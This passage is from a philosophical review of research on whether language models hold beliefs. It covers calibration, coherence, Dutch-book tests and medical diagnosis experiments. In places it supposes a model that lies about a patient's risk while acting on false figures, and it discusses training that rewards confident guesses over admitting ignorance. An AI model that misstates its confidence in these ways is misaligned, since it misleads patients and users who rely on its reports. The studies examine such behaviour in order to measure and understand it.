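Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid some of these difficulties by giving the model the same evidence in two separate conversations and assuming nothing about its preferences. In one conversation, the model stated how likely a patient was to have a condition. In the other, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases per task and repeating each five times.

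If the stated probability is the belief behind the diagnosis, it should reflect all the relevant information the model has extracted about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 20 of the 100, and 10 of those 20 have it, compared with 20 of the other 80. The diagnosis separates patients with a 50 per cent risk from patients with a 25 per cent risk, although the model stated the same probability for all of them.

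All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the actual frequencies of illness didn't help, so the problem wasn't just that the probabilities were too high or too low. But most of the failures were small. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent. For Llama, the reduction was 15 per cent. The reduction also differed greatly by task, averaging 16 per cent for heart disease but only 2 per cent for fever.

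Yamin and colleagues interpret a failure as a sign that the model has information it didn't report. But the test allows for chance in the model's decisions and not in its reports, so a noisy report could also produce a failure. For example, if the model's credence is 0.25 for one patient and 0.40 for another, random sampling might lead it to report 30 per cent for both. The diagnosis would then add information because it is a second noisy measurement, even if the same credence lay behind the report and the diagnosis. Smolin and Wilder, who treat every answer as a noisy sign of one degree of belief, found less information left over in the decisions of their most capable models.

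Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. When a model gives a higher probability that a patient is ill, it should be more inclined to choose the options that are better if she is ill. Choices clearly followed this pattern in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it. The other six results were compatible with the pattern but didn't establish a steady rise. Together with the small failures on the previous test, this suggests that the stronger models' reports are close to the beliefs that would explain their diagnoses.

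The same reports were often incoherent with one another. For example, if a model doesn't know whether a patient exercises, its probability that she has diabetes should be the average of the probabilities it would give if she did and if she didn't, weighted by how likely each is. The models' numbers usually departed from this rule much more than those of a simple statistical program trained on the same data, and models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well here. Hofweber and colleagues' distinction between having credences and having rational ones helps explain this, because a number can guide a model's decisions about a patient without being consistent with the other numbers it gives.

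Yamin and colleagues prove that their two conditions are all that anyone can test from stated probabilities and choices in a single task without assuming anything about the model's preferences. A model that passed both would be indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from a roughly rational agent that believed what it said. But a lying model could also pass, for example if it privately put a patient's risk at 60 per cent, said 20 per cent, and then treated her and everyone else as though its false figures were true.

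## What calibration shows about belief

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. If a model gives a risk of 20 per cent to patients of whom 60 per cent turn out to be ill, its figures are badly calibrated, even if it acts on them consistently. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) describe calibration as the main criterion researchers use to judge models' confidence, and argue that it is not enough.

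### Two calibrated forecasters

Researchers rarely have many forecasts of exactly 0.8, so they sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success across the bins, weighted by how many forecasts each contains:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in bin b − share of true claims in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total number. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE of 0. ECE depends partly on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin.

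The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are true. Mira gives every claim a probability of 0.6, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Tom gives 0.9 to 60 of the claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.15 to the other 40, of which 6 are true. He is perfectly calibrated too, but his Brier score is

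(54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.85² + 34 × 0.15²) / 100 = 0.105.

Mira needs to know only that 60 per cent of the claims are true, whereas Tom has some idea which ones are true. Both kinds of forecaster can have an ECE of 0, so that score doesn't distinguish between them.

The Brier score also gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. If her credence in a claim is p and she reports r, she expects a score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is lowest, and so best, when r = p. But this only works if the forecaster wants a good score or has been rewarded for one in training. Calculating the score after a model has answered gives the model no reason to report what it believes.

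### Calibration without coherence

Let p be a true statement and q a false one. A forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to both p and q, 0 to not-p, and 1 to not-q. Half of the statements she assigned 0.5 are true, the one she assigned 0 is false, and the one she assigned 1 is true, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her probabilities for p and not-p sum to 0.5, and those for q and not-q sum to 1.5.

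She could become coherent by changing her reports to 0.75 for both p and not-q, and 0.25 for both q and not-p. This would improve her Brier score from 0.125 to 0.0625, and would have improved it whether or not p and q were true. But she would no longer be calibrated, because everything she gives 0.75 is true and everything she gives 0.25 is false. Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration either. Someone who lives in a desert and every day gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 is coherent but badly calibrated.

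*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tests for incoherence in Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Jev's developer says it trained the model to make calibrated decisions. The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels. For example, the model might read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the axioms of probability determine how the answers to related questions must fit together. The researchers can check whether they do without knowing which label is correct.

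Jev gave one probability that a label applied and, when asked separately, another that it did not. The two should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, answered the same questions without being allowed to reason first. Its sum was off by 0.122 using the probabilities it stated, and by 0.293 using its probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. By the token measure, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

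Qwen's token probabilities tended to sum to less than 1, while its stated probabilities tended to sum to more than 1, so its incoherence depends at least partly on how the probabilities are measured. Qwen is also only one fairly small model. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement were almost perfectly coherent.

A coherence test can sometimes detect poor calibration. Since exactly one of the three labels is correct, a model's probabilities for single labels should average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, so it was too confident in these statements overall, as well as incoherent. This average misses errors that cancel out across items, though comparing the answers about one item can reveal them. A model could also pass both tests with no information about the items. If it always gave 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not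 X", it would be coherent and perfectly calibrated but as uninformative as Mira.

Matta and colleagues report a different kind of incoherence in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed with one another, and compared two-step questions, such as where the director of a film was born, with the second step alone, in which the director was named. In 31 per cent of cases, the model was less confident on the second, supposedly easier question. But this need not be irrational. A woman may be sure of the director's birthplace because she thinks Steven Spielberg made the film, and she should become less sure if she learns that the director is somebody she has never heard of.

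### Rationality or reliability

The strongest reason to regard calibration as a norm of rationality comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who argued in 1982 that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. If she gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 days, she expects about 70 wet days. If only 40 are wet, she has evidence that her forecasts are flawed, and ignoring it would be irrational. Calibration also measures credences against the facts, so it seems to do for them some of what the truth norm does for full beliefs.

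But a person can be badly calibrated without being irrational. Suppose a casino has secretly loaded a die to land on six half the time. A gambler who gives six a probability of 1/6 is badly calibrated, although her credence fits her evidence. Another gambler who gives it 1/2 because six is his lucky number is calibrated by accident. A forecaster can even improve her calibration by being dishonest. If she has given 0.9 to 54 claims and all of them are true, she looks underconfident. She can correct this by giving 0.9 to six more claims she is certain are false.

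Instruments can be calibrated too. A barometer's maker could record how often rain followed each reading and print the frequencies on the dial. In a stable climate, the dial would give well-calibrated probabilities of rain, but nobody would say that the barometer believes it will rain. If its owner moved to a wetter town, the probabilities would be wrong until somebody printed a new dial, but this would make the barometer unreliable rather than irrational.

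Calibration is better treated as a measure of reliability. Rationality is better judged by how a forecaster responds to evidence that her confidence is too high or too low. For example, a gambler who thinks a die is fair, then sees it land on six in 100 of 200 throws, ought to raise her credence that the next throw will be a six.

Kim requires that beliefs be subject to evaluation by norms of rationality. We can score a barometer's readings for calibration in the same way as a model's outputs, so a calibration score doesn't show that a norm of rationality applies to the model, and a bad score doesn't show that the model is irrational. If Kim meant that norms must regulate a believer's output, we need to know whether the model's confidence changes in response to evidence.

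*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provides some early evidence that it can. The researchers trained models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The predicted probability nevertheless rose when the researchers added a relevant source text or a hint towards solving a maths problem, and it also responded appropriately to misleading hints. Of two models with similar ability, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions didn't depend only on how hard the questions were. The predictions were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task, but their response to evidence matters more for Kim's purposes.

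### Why pre-trained models are calibrated

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were clearly not well calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that pre-trained models with up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They took the probability a model gave to each letter as its confidence in that option. Calibration was generally better in larger models and when the prompt included a few examples.

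Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", which even the largest model was biased against choosing. A person who is 80 per cent sure that George Washington was the first American president should be just as sure if "none of the above" replaces one of the wrong answers. The models may therefore have been well calibrated on the original questions because they compared a few concrete options, without separately assessing whether each was true.

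*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pre-training should produce calibration. Suppose all the texts to which a model gives a probability above a certain threshold make up 30 per cent of what it would write but only 20 per cent of the text it is learning from. Scaling down the probabilities of these texts by the same factor, and raising the rest to compensate, would make the model a better predictor. Pre-training makes improvements like this, so a well-trained model should have little of this error left.

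This explanation concerns how often things appear in text and doesn't involve belief. A model trained on medical books from before 1600 could be well calibrated about how often those books blame fevers on the humours, but confidently wrong about what causes fevers. Hofweber and colleagues can therefore accept that pre-trained models are calibrated and still call them arational.

Calibration of this kind requires some false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well should sometimes make things up, even under ideal conditions. The later paper extends the argument to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for instance, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A program that answered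 a fixed list of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Admitting ignorance isn't irrational, so this kind of calibration can't be a norm of belief.

### Training that rewards guesses

Post-training seemed at first to damage calibration. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings looked very poorly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two possible answers, that temperature turns a probability of 99 per cent into about 86 per cent. It never changes which answer is more probable, so the models' original probabilities were too extreme but still contained useful information about which answers were likely to be right. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 also showed good calibration before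 reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

A more recent comparison suggests that the effect isn't always so simple. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version that had received further training on ratings. The extra training slightly improved calibration, reducing the error from 0.365 to 0.325 on a measure similar to ECE, but it made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Mira would score 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Tom 0.875. The model's AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498. The comparison used only 200 questions per task, so the small change in calibration may be due to chance.

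Kalai and colleagues suggest a reason why post-trained models state falsehoods confidently. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who optimise models for such tests will therefore encourage guessing. This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment that isolates the effect of grading.

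On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a state's standard of correctness depends on its function, so it matters what this training rewards. A state performs its function if it helps the model choose the answer most likely to be true. Truth still matters, because the model loses a point if the state ranks a false answer above the true one. But the reward doesn't discourage the model from presenting a guess as a certainty. A pupil who writes "30 September" because a blank would earn no marks doesn't necessarily believe it. Similarly, a model's confident sentence may be a best guess, even if the states behind it are supposed to track the truth.

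The argument also leaves open whether the model has a credence that its answers don't express. Kalai and colleagues describe a test-taker who has beliefs about the answer and works out that guessing raises the expected score. A model might instead have learned never to say "I don't know", without estimating its chance of being right.

Their proposed remedy could help to distinguish these possibilities. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

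p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure should say "I don't know". With a target of 0.5 it should answer. A model with no estimate of its own chances could hardly adjust its answers well as the target changed. This resembles Smolin and Wilder's test, in which models had to decide whether to screen patients at different thresholds of risk. If developers also used such scoring in training, the model's states would have the function of getting the degree of confidence right, as well as the answer.

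### Models of 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a probability that their answer was correct. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

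Some of the questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models tended to give a probability of 25 per cent on these, although they guessed right considerably more often than that. The prompt had told them that 25 per cent was the baseline for random guessing, so the figure may not be a sign of modesty. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge, a stated probability may partly reflect the instructions.

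Results for the same model can differ greatly between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, but *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro among models whose average confidence was 99 to 100 per cent, although they were right only 56 to 72 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did well in both studies. In the second, its accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8 per cent, and its expected calibration error was 0.027. Calibration is therefore a property of a model on a particular set of questions, asked in a particular way. A model's score on trivia can't show whether its confidence in its medical answers is reliable.

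A model can also be fairly well calibrated on a task that it mostly fails. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of only 0.13, though just 41 per cent of its answers were correct. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had calibration errors of 0.12, and the other models had larger errors.

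Overconfidence persists in more capable models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 per cent but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on one version of the questions and mildly overconfident on the other.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found a far larger gap when they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about its own mathematical abilities (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. After the researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated, the model's average stated probability for the remaining 87 was 0.617, but it settled only nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than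 the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

Even so, the model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at least 0.75, but only five of the other 70. Its AUROC was 0.714. These results rest on only nine successes, some of which used related methods, but they suggest that the model's ratings carried some information about which problems it could solve.

The model may also look more overconfident than it would on somebody else's list because of how it chose the problems. If its estimates were noisy, those that were too high were more likely to pass the 50 per cent mark. A mathematician who picked her own problems would face the same risk. After settling only nine of 87, she should lower her estimates for the next list. Whether the model would do the same is a better test of its rationality than its score on this list.

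## What consistency tests show about belief

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing which of its claims are true, so they can use questions that nobody can answer yet. If a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and, in a separate conversation, gives no rain 0.6, the figures are inconsistent because they add up to more than 1. It is harder to explain the mismatch and to decide whether it counts against the model having beliefs about the weather at all.

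### Why credences should be coherent

One argument, which goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, is about bets. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, and will bet at prices that match. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 35 cents that pays 50 cents if it rains, and another for 30 cents that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. She has paid 65 cents and will get back 50 whether or not it rains, so the bookmaker is guaranteed a gain of 15 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a person who bets at her own credences is open to a Dutch book if, and only if, those credences violate the axioms of probability.

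She could refuse to bet, and a language model has no money to lose. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss only reveals a fault that was already there. She values the two tickets at a total of 65 cents when she considers them one at a time, although together they are worth exactly 50 cents.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that doesn't depend on bets, and Hofweber and colleagues rely on it. It measures how far credences are from the truth, for instance by adding up the squared errors that the Brier score averages. If the woman changed her credences to 0.55 and 0.45, her total error would be smaller whether it rained or not:

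| Credences in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. No alternative to a coherent set is closer in every case.

Joyce's argument gives a reason to change one's credences only if they are supposed to be close to the truth. Suppose a pre-trained model has learned from surveys in which people tended to agree with whatever the interviewer suggested. In one group, 70 per cent said yes when asked whether it would rain, and in another, 60 per cent said yes when asked whether it would stay dry. For predicting the next word, 0.7 and 0.6 are exactly right, and the coherent values 0.55 and 0.45 would be worse. Hofweber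 and colleagues therefore apply Joyce's argument only to models whose training gave their states the aim of being true. De Finetti's argument depends on a different assumption, that credences act as prices for bets. That is doubtful for the models that Pal and colleagues found betting against their own stated confidence.

### Dutch books against fifteen models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) acted as bookmaker against 15 models. They collected 365,100 answers, most of them from the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The questions covered 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025. The model saw the stock's returns over the previous 60 days and had to forecast whether the next day's return would fall into one of four ranges: more than one standard deviation below zero, up to one below, up to one above, or more than one above. These ranges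 combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. In the main test, the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two figures ought to add up to the third, but they sum to only 0.7833. An opponent could bet on the two narrow ranges and against the wide one, staking a third of a unit on each, and gain

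(0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 = 0.011

whatever the stock did. With 14 events it is rarely obvious which bets to combine, so Andrews and Sarkar used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution within fixed limits. It found the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee with one unit of stakes. This profit is also a measure of distance. It equals the largest change to any single probability in the smallest correction that would make the whole set coherent. For the credences 0.7 and 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, and each number moves by 0.15, which is the bookmaker's profit.

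The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On a typical stock-day, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, probably because the next day's return is so hard to predict that even the best forecaster can't do much better than the worst. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (the rank correlation was 0.91).

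Coherence also depended on how the researchers asked. They added a short note from the user to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts, such as that he had drunk coffee that morning, that his phone battery was at 70 per cent, or that his gut told him the probability was around 70 per cent. Irrelevant details like these could make its forecasts ten times as incoherent. A user's gut feeling might be weak evidence about a stock, but the same note accompanied every question, so the user was giving 70 per cent for an event in one conversation and for its opposite in another. If the model responded by raising its probability for the event from 0.30 to 0.40 and kept the opposite at 0.70, the two would sum to 1.1.

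When one prompt contained all 14 questions, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. This doesn't show that its separate answers came from one coherent set of credences, because, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out, a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers fit by simple arithmetic. But to do that arithmetic, the model has to recognise which events exclude one another and choose one number in light of the others, based on the events they refer to. No almanac does that, so the result is some evidence that the model meets Kim's requirement on the reading that excludes almanacs.

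Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to what the model believes, and they make no claim about belief.

### Elections, sources and probabilities

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models' forecasts of public events with ten checks. Some are simple, such as checking whether a model gives the same probability to two wordings of one question. Others involve conditional probabilities. If a model gives a politician a 50 per cent chance of winning her party's nomination, and a 60 per cent chance of winning the election if she is nominated, it should give her a 30 per cent chance of doing both.

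OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often failed even the simple checks. A failure meant a mismatch at least as serious as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from prediction sites, o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the negation checks and 56 per cent of the rewording checks. Across the models tested, those that did worse on the conditional check also tended to forecast worse, with a correlation between incoherence and Brier score of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. This weaker link is unsurprising because a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question passes the negation check perfectly.

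Newer models do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always passed the simple checks, and gave them a harder one. A model might read several reports about a claim, along with each source's record of past mistakes. It then estimates, in separate conversations, how likely the claim is, how likely it is that a certain source is careful, and how likely the claim is if that source is careful or careless. By the law of total probability,

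P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim | careful) + P(careless) × P(claim | careless).

If the source is 60 per cent likely to be careful, and the claim has a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't, the claim's overall probability should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the figure required for coherence by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were clearly less coherent. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while some of the less coherent models used thousands. Within every model, larger mismatches tended to come with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, because when two estimates of the same probability differ widely, at least one must be far from the truth.

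### Neighbouring facts

The tests so far compare the probabilities a model assigns to logically related statements. Kim had a wider network of evidential relations in mind. On his view, a model that reliably answers one question but can't answer related ones may not have the belief its answer suggests.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the context included several supposed peers who favoured Jacob Palis.

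The researchers then tested whether related knowledge makes an answer more secure. They compiled 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring questions on what one would need to know first, what follows from the fact, and related topics. A fact's score is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, multiplied by the geometric mean of its success rates on the neighbouring questions. If a model is always right about Viana but answers two neighbouring questions correctly only 90 and 40 per cent of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

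One study took the facts that a model had always got right and ranked them by how well the model knew neighbouring facts. It then compared the top and bottom 35 per cent. After misleading remarks from peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent on the top group and by 28.8 per cent on the bottom group. Three other models showed similar gaps.

This fits Kim's picture, because answers that belong to a richer network are harder to change. But repetition may explain this instead of the network. A model trained on a lot of text about Viana will get more of the neighbouring facts right, and will also have seen the answer more often. The score also measures whether neighbouring answers are true, not whether they fit together, so a consistent but mistaken view of Viana's career would score badly. And changing an answer isn't always a fault, since the agreement of several peers is some evidence.

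Kim's claim also concerns content, not just stability. If the model named Viana 30 times out of 30 but could not identify him as a mathematician, or even as a person, we would have reason to think it had merely associated a name with a question. The facts in the bottom group were not that isolated; they only had lower scores than the rest.

### What a failed test could mean

The model that gives rain a probability of 0.7 in one conversation and no rain 0.6 in another might hold both credences, which would make it an irrational believer. The case for this is strongest if the model uses both numbers to make choices. For example, it might recommend an umbrella when told to do so only if rain is more than 65 per cent likely, and recommend leaving the umbrella at home when told to do so only if dry weather is more than 55 per cent likely. It would then be acting on both credences, as an incoherent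 person might.

A model's answers may be incoherent even if its credences are coherent, because the answers may report those credences inaccurately. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy sign of one degree of belief, and they note that people are also bad at turning vague beliefs into exact numbers. If the errors are random, they should change when the question is repeated or reworded. Potash tested this by asking some questions in three wordings, including "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". On the first wording, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average, but GLM's incoherence was mostly noise. Its mismatches varied so much with the wording that, after a correction for noise, the remainder was not clearly different from zero. Gemini's mismatches tended to persist across wordings, with a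 typical size of about 7 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent.

Random noise also explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about stocks. The model gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95 per cent of the questions, and averaging the attempts made its forecasts only slightly more coherent. But a consistent error can also come from how a model reports its credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 in rain and 0.45 in no rain, but always overstates the probability of whichever event the question mentions by 0.15. It will report 0.7 and 0.6 every time. Its choices could reveal the error. If it recommends an umbrella when the threshold for taking one is a 50 per cent chance of rain, but not when the threshold is 60 per cent, it is acting on a credence of about 0.55 and misreporting it.

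The two answers might also belong to different believers, if each conversation is a separate believer. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole set of questions, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree. He and Sarkar did this in their experiment, but they still asked most of their questions in separate conversations.

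Treating each conversation as a separate believer excuses less of the inconsistency than it seems to. GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly vary between attempts, so at the start of every conversation the model is disposed to give each of the conflicting forecasts if asked for it alone. If beliefs are dispositions, as on an account like Schwitzgebel's, that is a reason to ascribe the conflict to a single believer. However, the conflict almost vanishes when the model is asked all the questions together. People can also give careless answers one at a time and correct them when they see them side by side.

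Finally, the model may have no credence about rain. It might produce a plausible percentage for each question without any common state behind the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein would take a large enough mismatch as a sign of this, but the two numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish it from incoherent belief. If the model has no credence about rain, its 0.7 should also fail to predict its advice about umbrellas, or its view of whether tomorrow's picnic will go ahead. If the number does predict these things, the model looks more like an incoherent believer.

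### The standard set by the training text

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that an incoherent model may be doing what its pre-training on contradictory text required, even if later training requires it to be consistent.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows that a model can give the same claim different probabilities depending on how a question is worded, even if every author in the training text is consistent. Suppose half the authors say that a certain herb cures fever and half deny it. Of the believers, 70 per cent write informally, and of the deniers, 70 per cent write formally. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after an informal question and 0.3 after a formal one. A trader could buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the herb works for 30 cents, sell an identical one for 70, and keep 40 cents whether or not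 it works. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model's predictions are already perfect. The probabilities differ because style in the training text is evidence of who is writing, and so of what comes next, even though a user's style is no evidence of whether the herb works.

In related experiments, Hofweber and his co-authors trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. They report that the model's probabilities seemed to track the text's incoherence, and they take this largely as a sign that norms of rationality affect the model. The result fits the standard of prediction at least as well, since a model that only predicted text would also track the incoherence.

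Contradictions in the training text can't explain every failure. GPT-OSS-120B was asked to forecast stock returns from after its release, so it wasn't repeating other people's conflicting forecasts of them. It could still have picked up careless ways of estimating from the people who wrote its training text.

### How much incoherence a believer can have

Kim doesn't say how rational a believer has to be. But people have beliefs, so minimal rationality can't require more coherence than people manage. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been politically active as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but nobody concluded that the participants had no beliefs about Linda.

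Potash mentions a theory that people make such errors because they estimate probabilities from samples. A woman asked about the chance of rain tomorrow might imagine ten versions of the day and find rain in seven. If she is then asked about dry weather, she imagines ten new versions and finds six of them dry. She will answer 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to more than 1, without having a settled opinion that is incoherent.

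A mismatch of that size is therefore no reason by itself to deny that a model has beliefs. GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.002 is far smaller, equivalent to giving rain 0.700 and no rain 0.304. Mistral Small's average of 0.199 is like giving rain 0.8 and no rain 0.6, and making an equally large error on most days. But Andrews and Sarkar tested only models, so we don't know how people would have scored on the same questions.

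It also matters how hard the incoherence is to notice. Checking whether a large set of credences is fully coherent is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for such problems. No person or computer can be expected to keep all its beliefs coherent, so minimal rationality should not require it. Models became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days. It is more reasonable to expect a believer not to give high probabilities to both rain and no rain, so failures there should count for more.

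It also matters whether a model's failures are concentrated or widespread. In Potash's test, DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few. An interpreter could attribute credences to it on most matters and hesitate only about the exceptions, as she would with a sensible person who had a few blind spots. She would have much less basis for attributing credences to a model that had the same average but was moderately incoherent about everything. On this evidence, the best current models are coherent enough for belief on the subjects tested, though Mistral Small's forecasts of stock returns probably are not.

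### Training a model to be consistent

If incoherence were the only reason to deny that a model has beliefs, developers could try to train it away. Dragonevskiy did this with a small Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. The penalty in training was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. On new claims, the typical profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a version trained only to answer factual questions.

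Two of the four runs, however, became coherent at the expense of accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by becoming extremely confident in answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. When he added a penalty for inaccurate credences, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and the models were on average about as accurate as those trained on facts alone.

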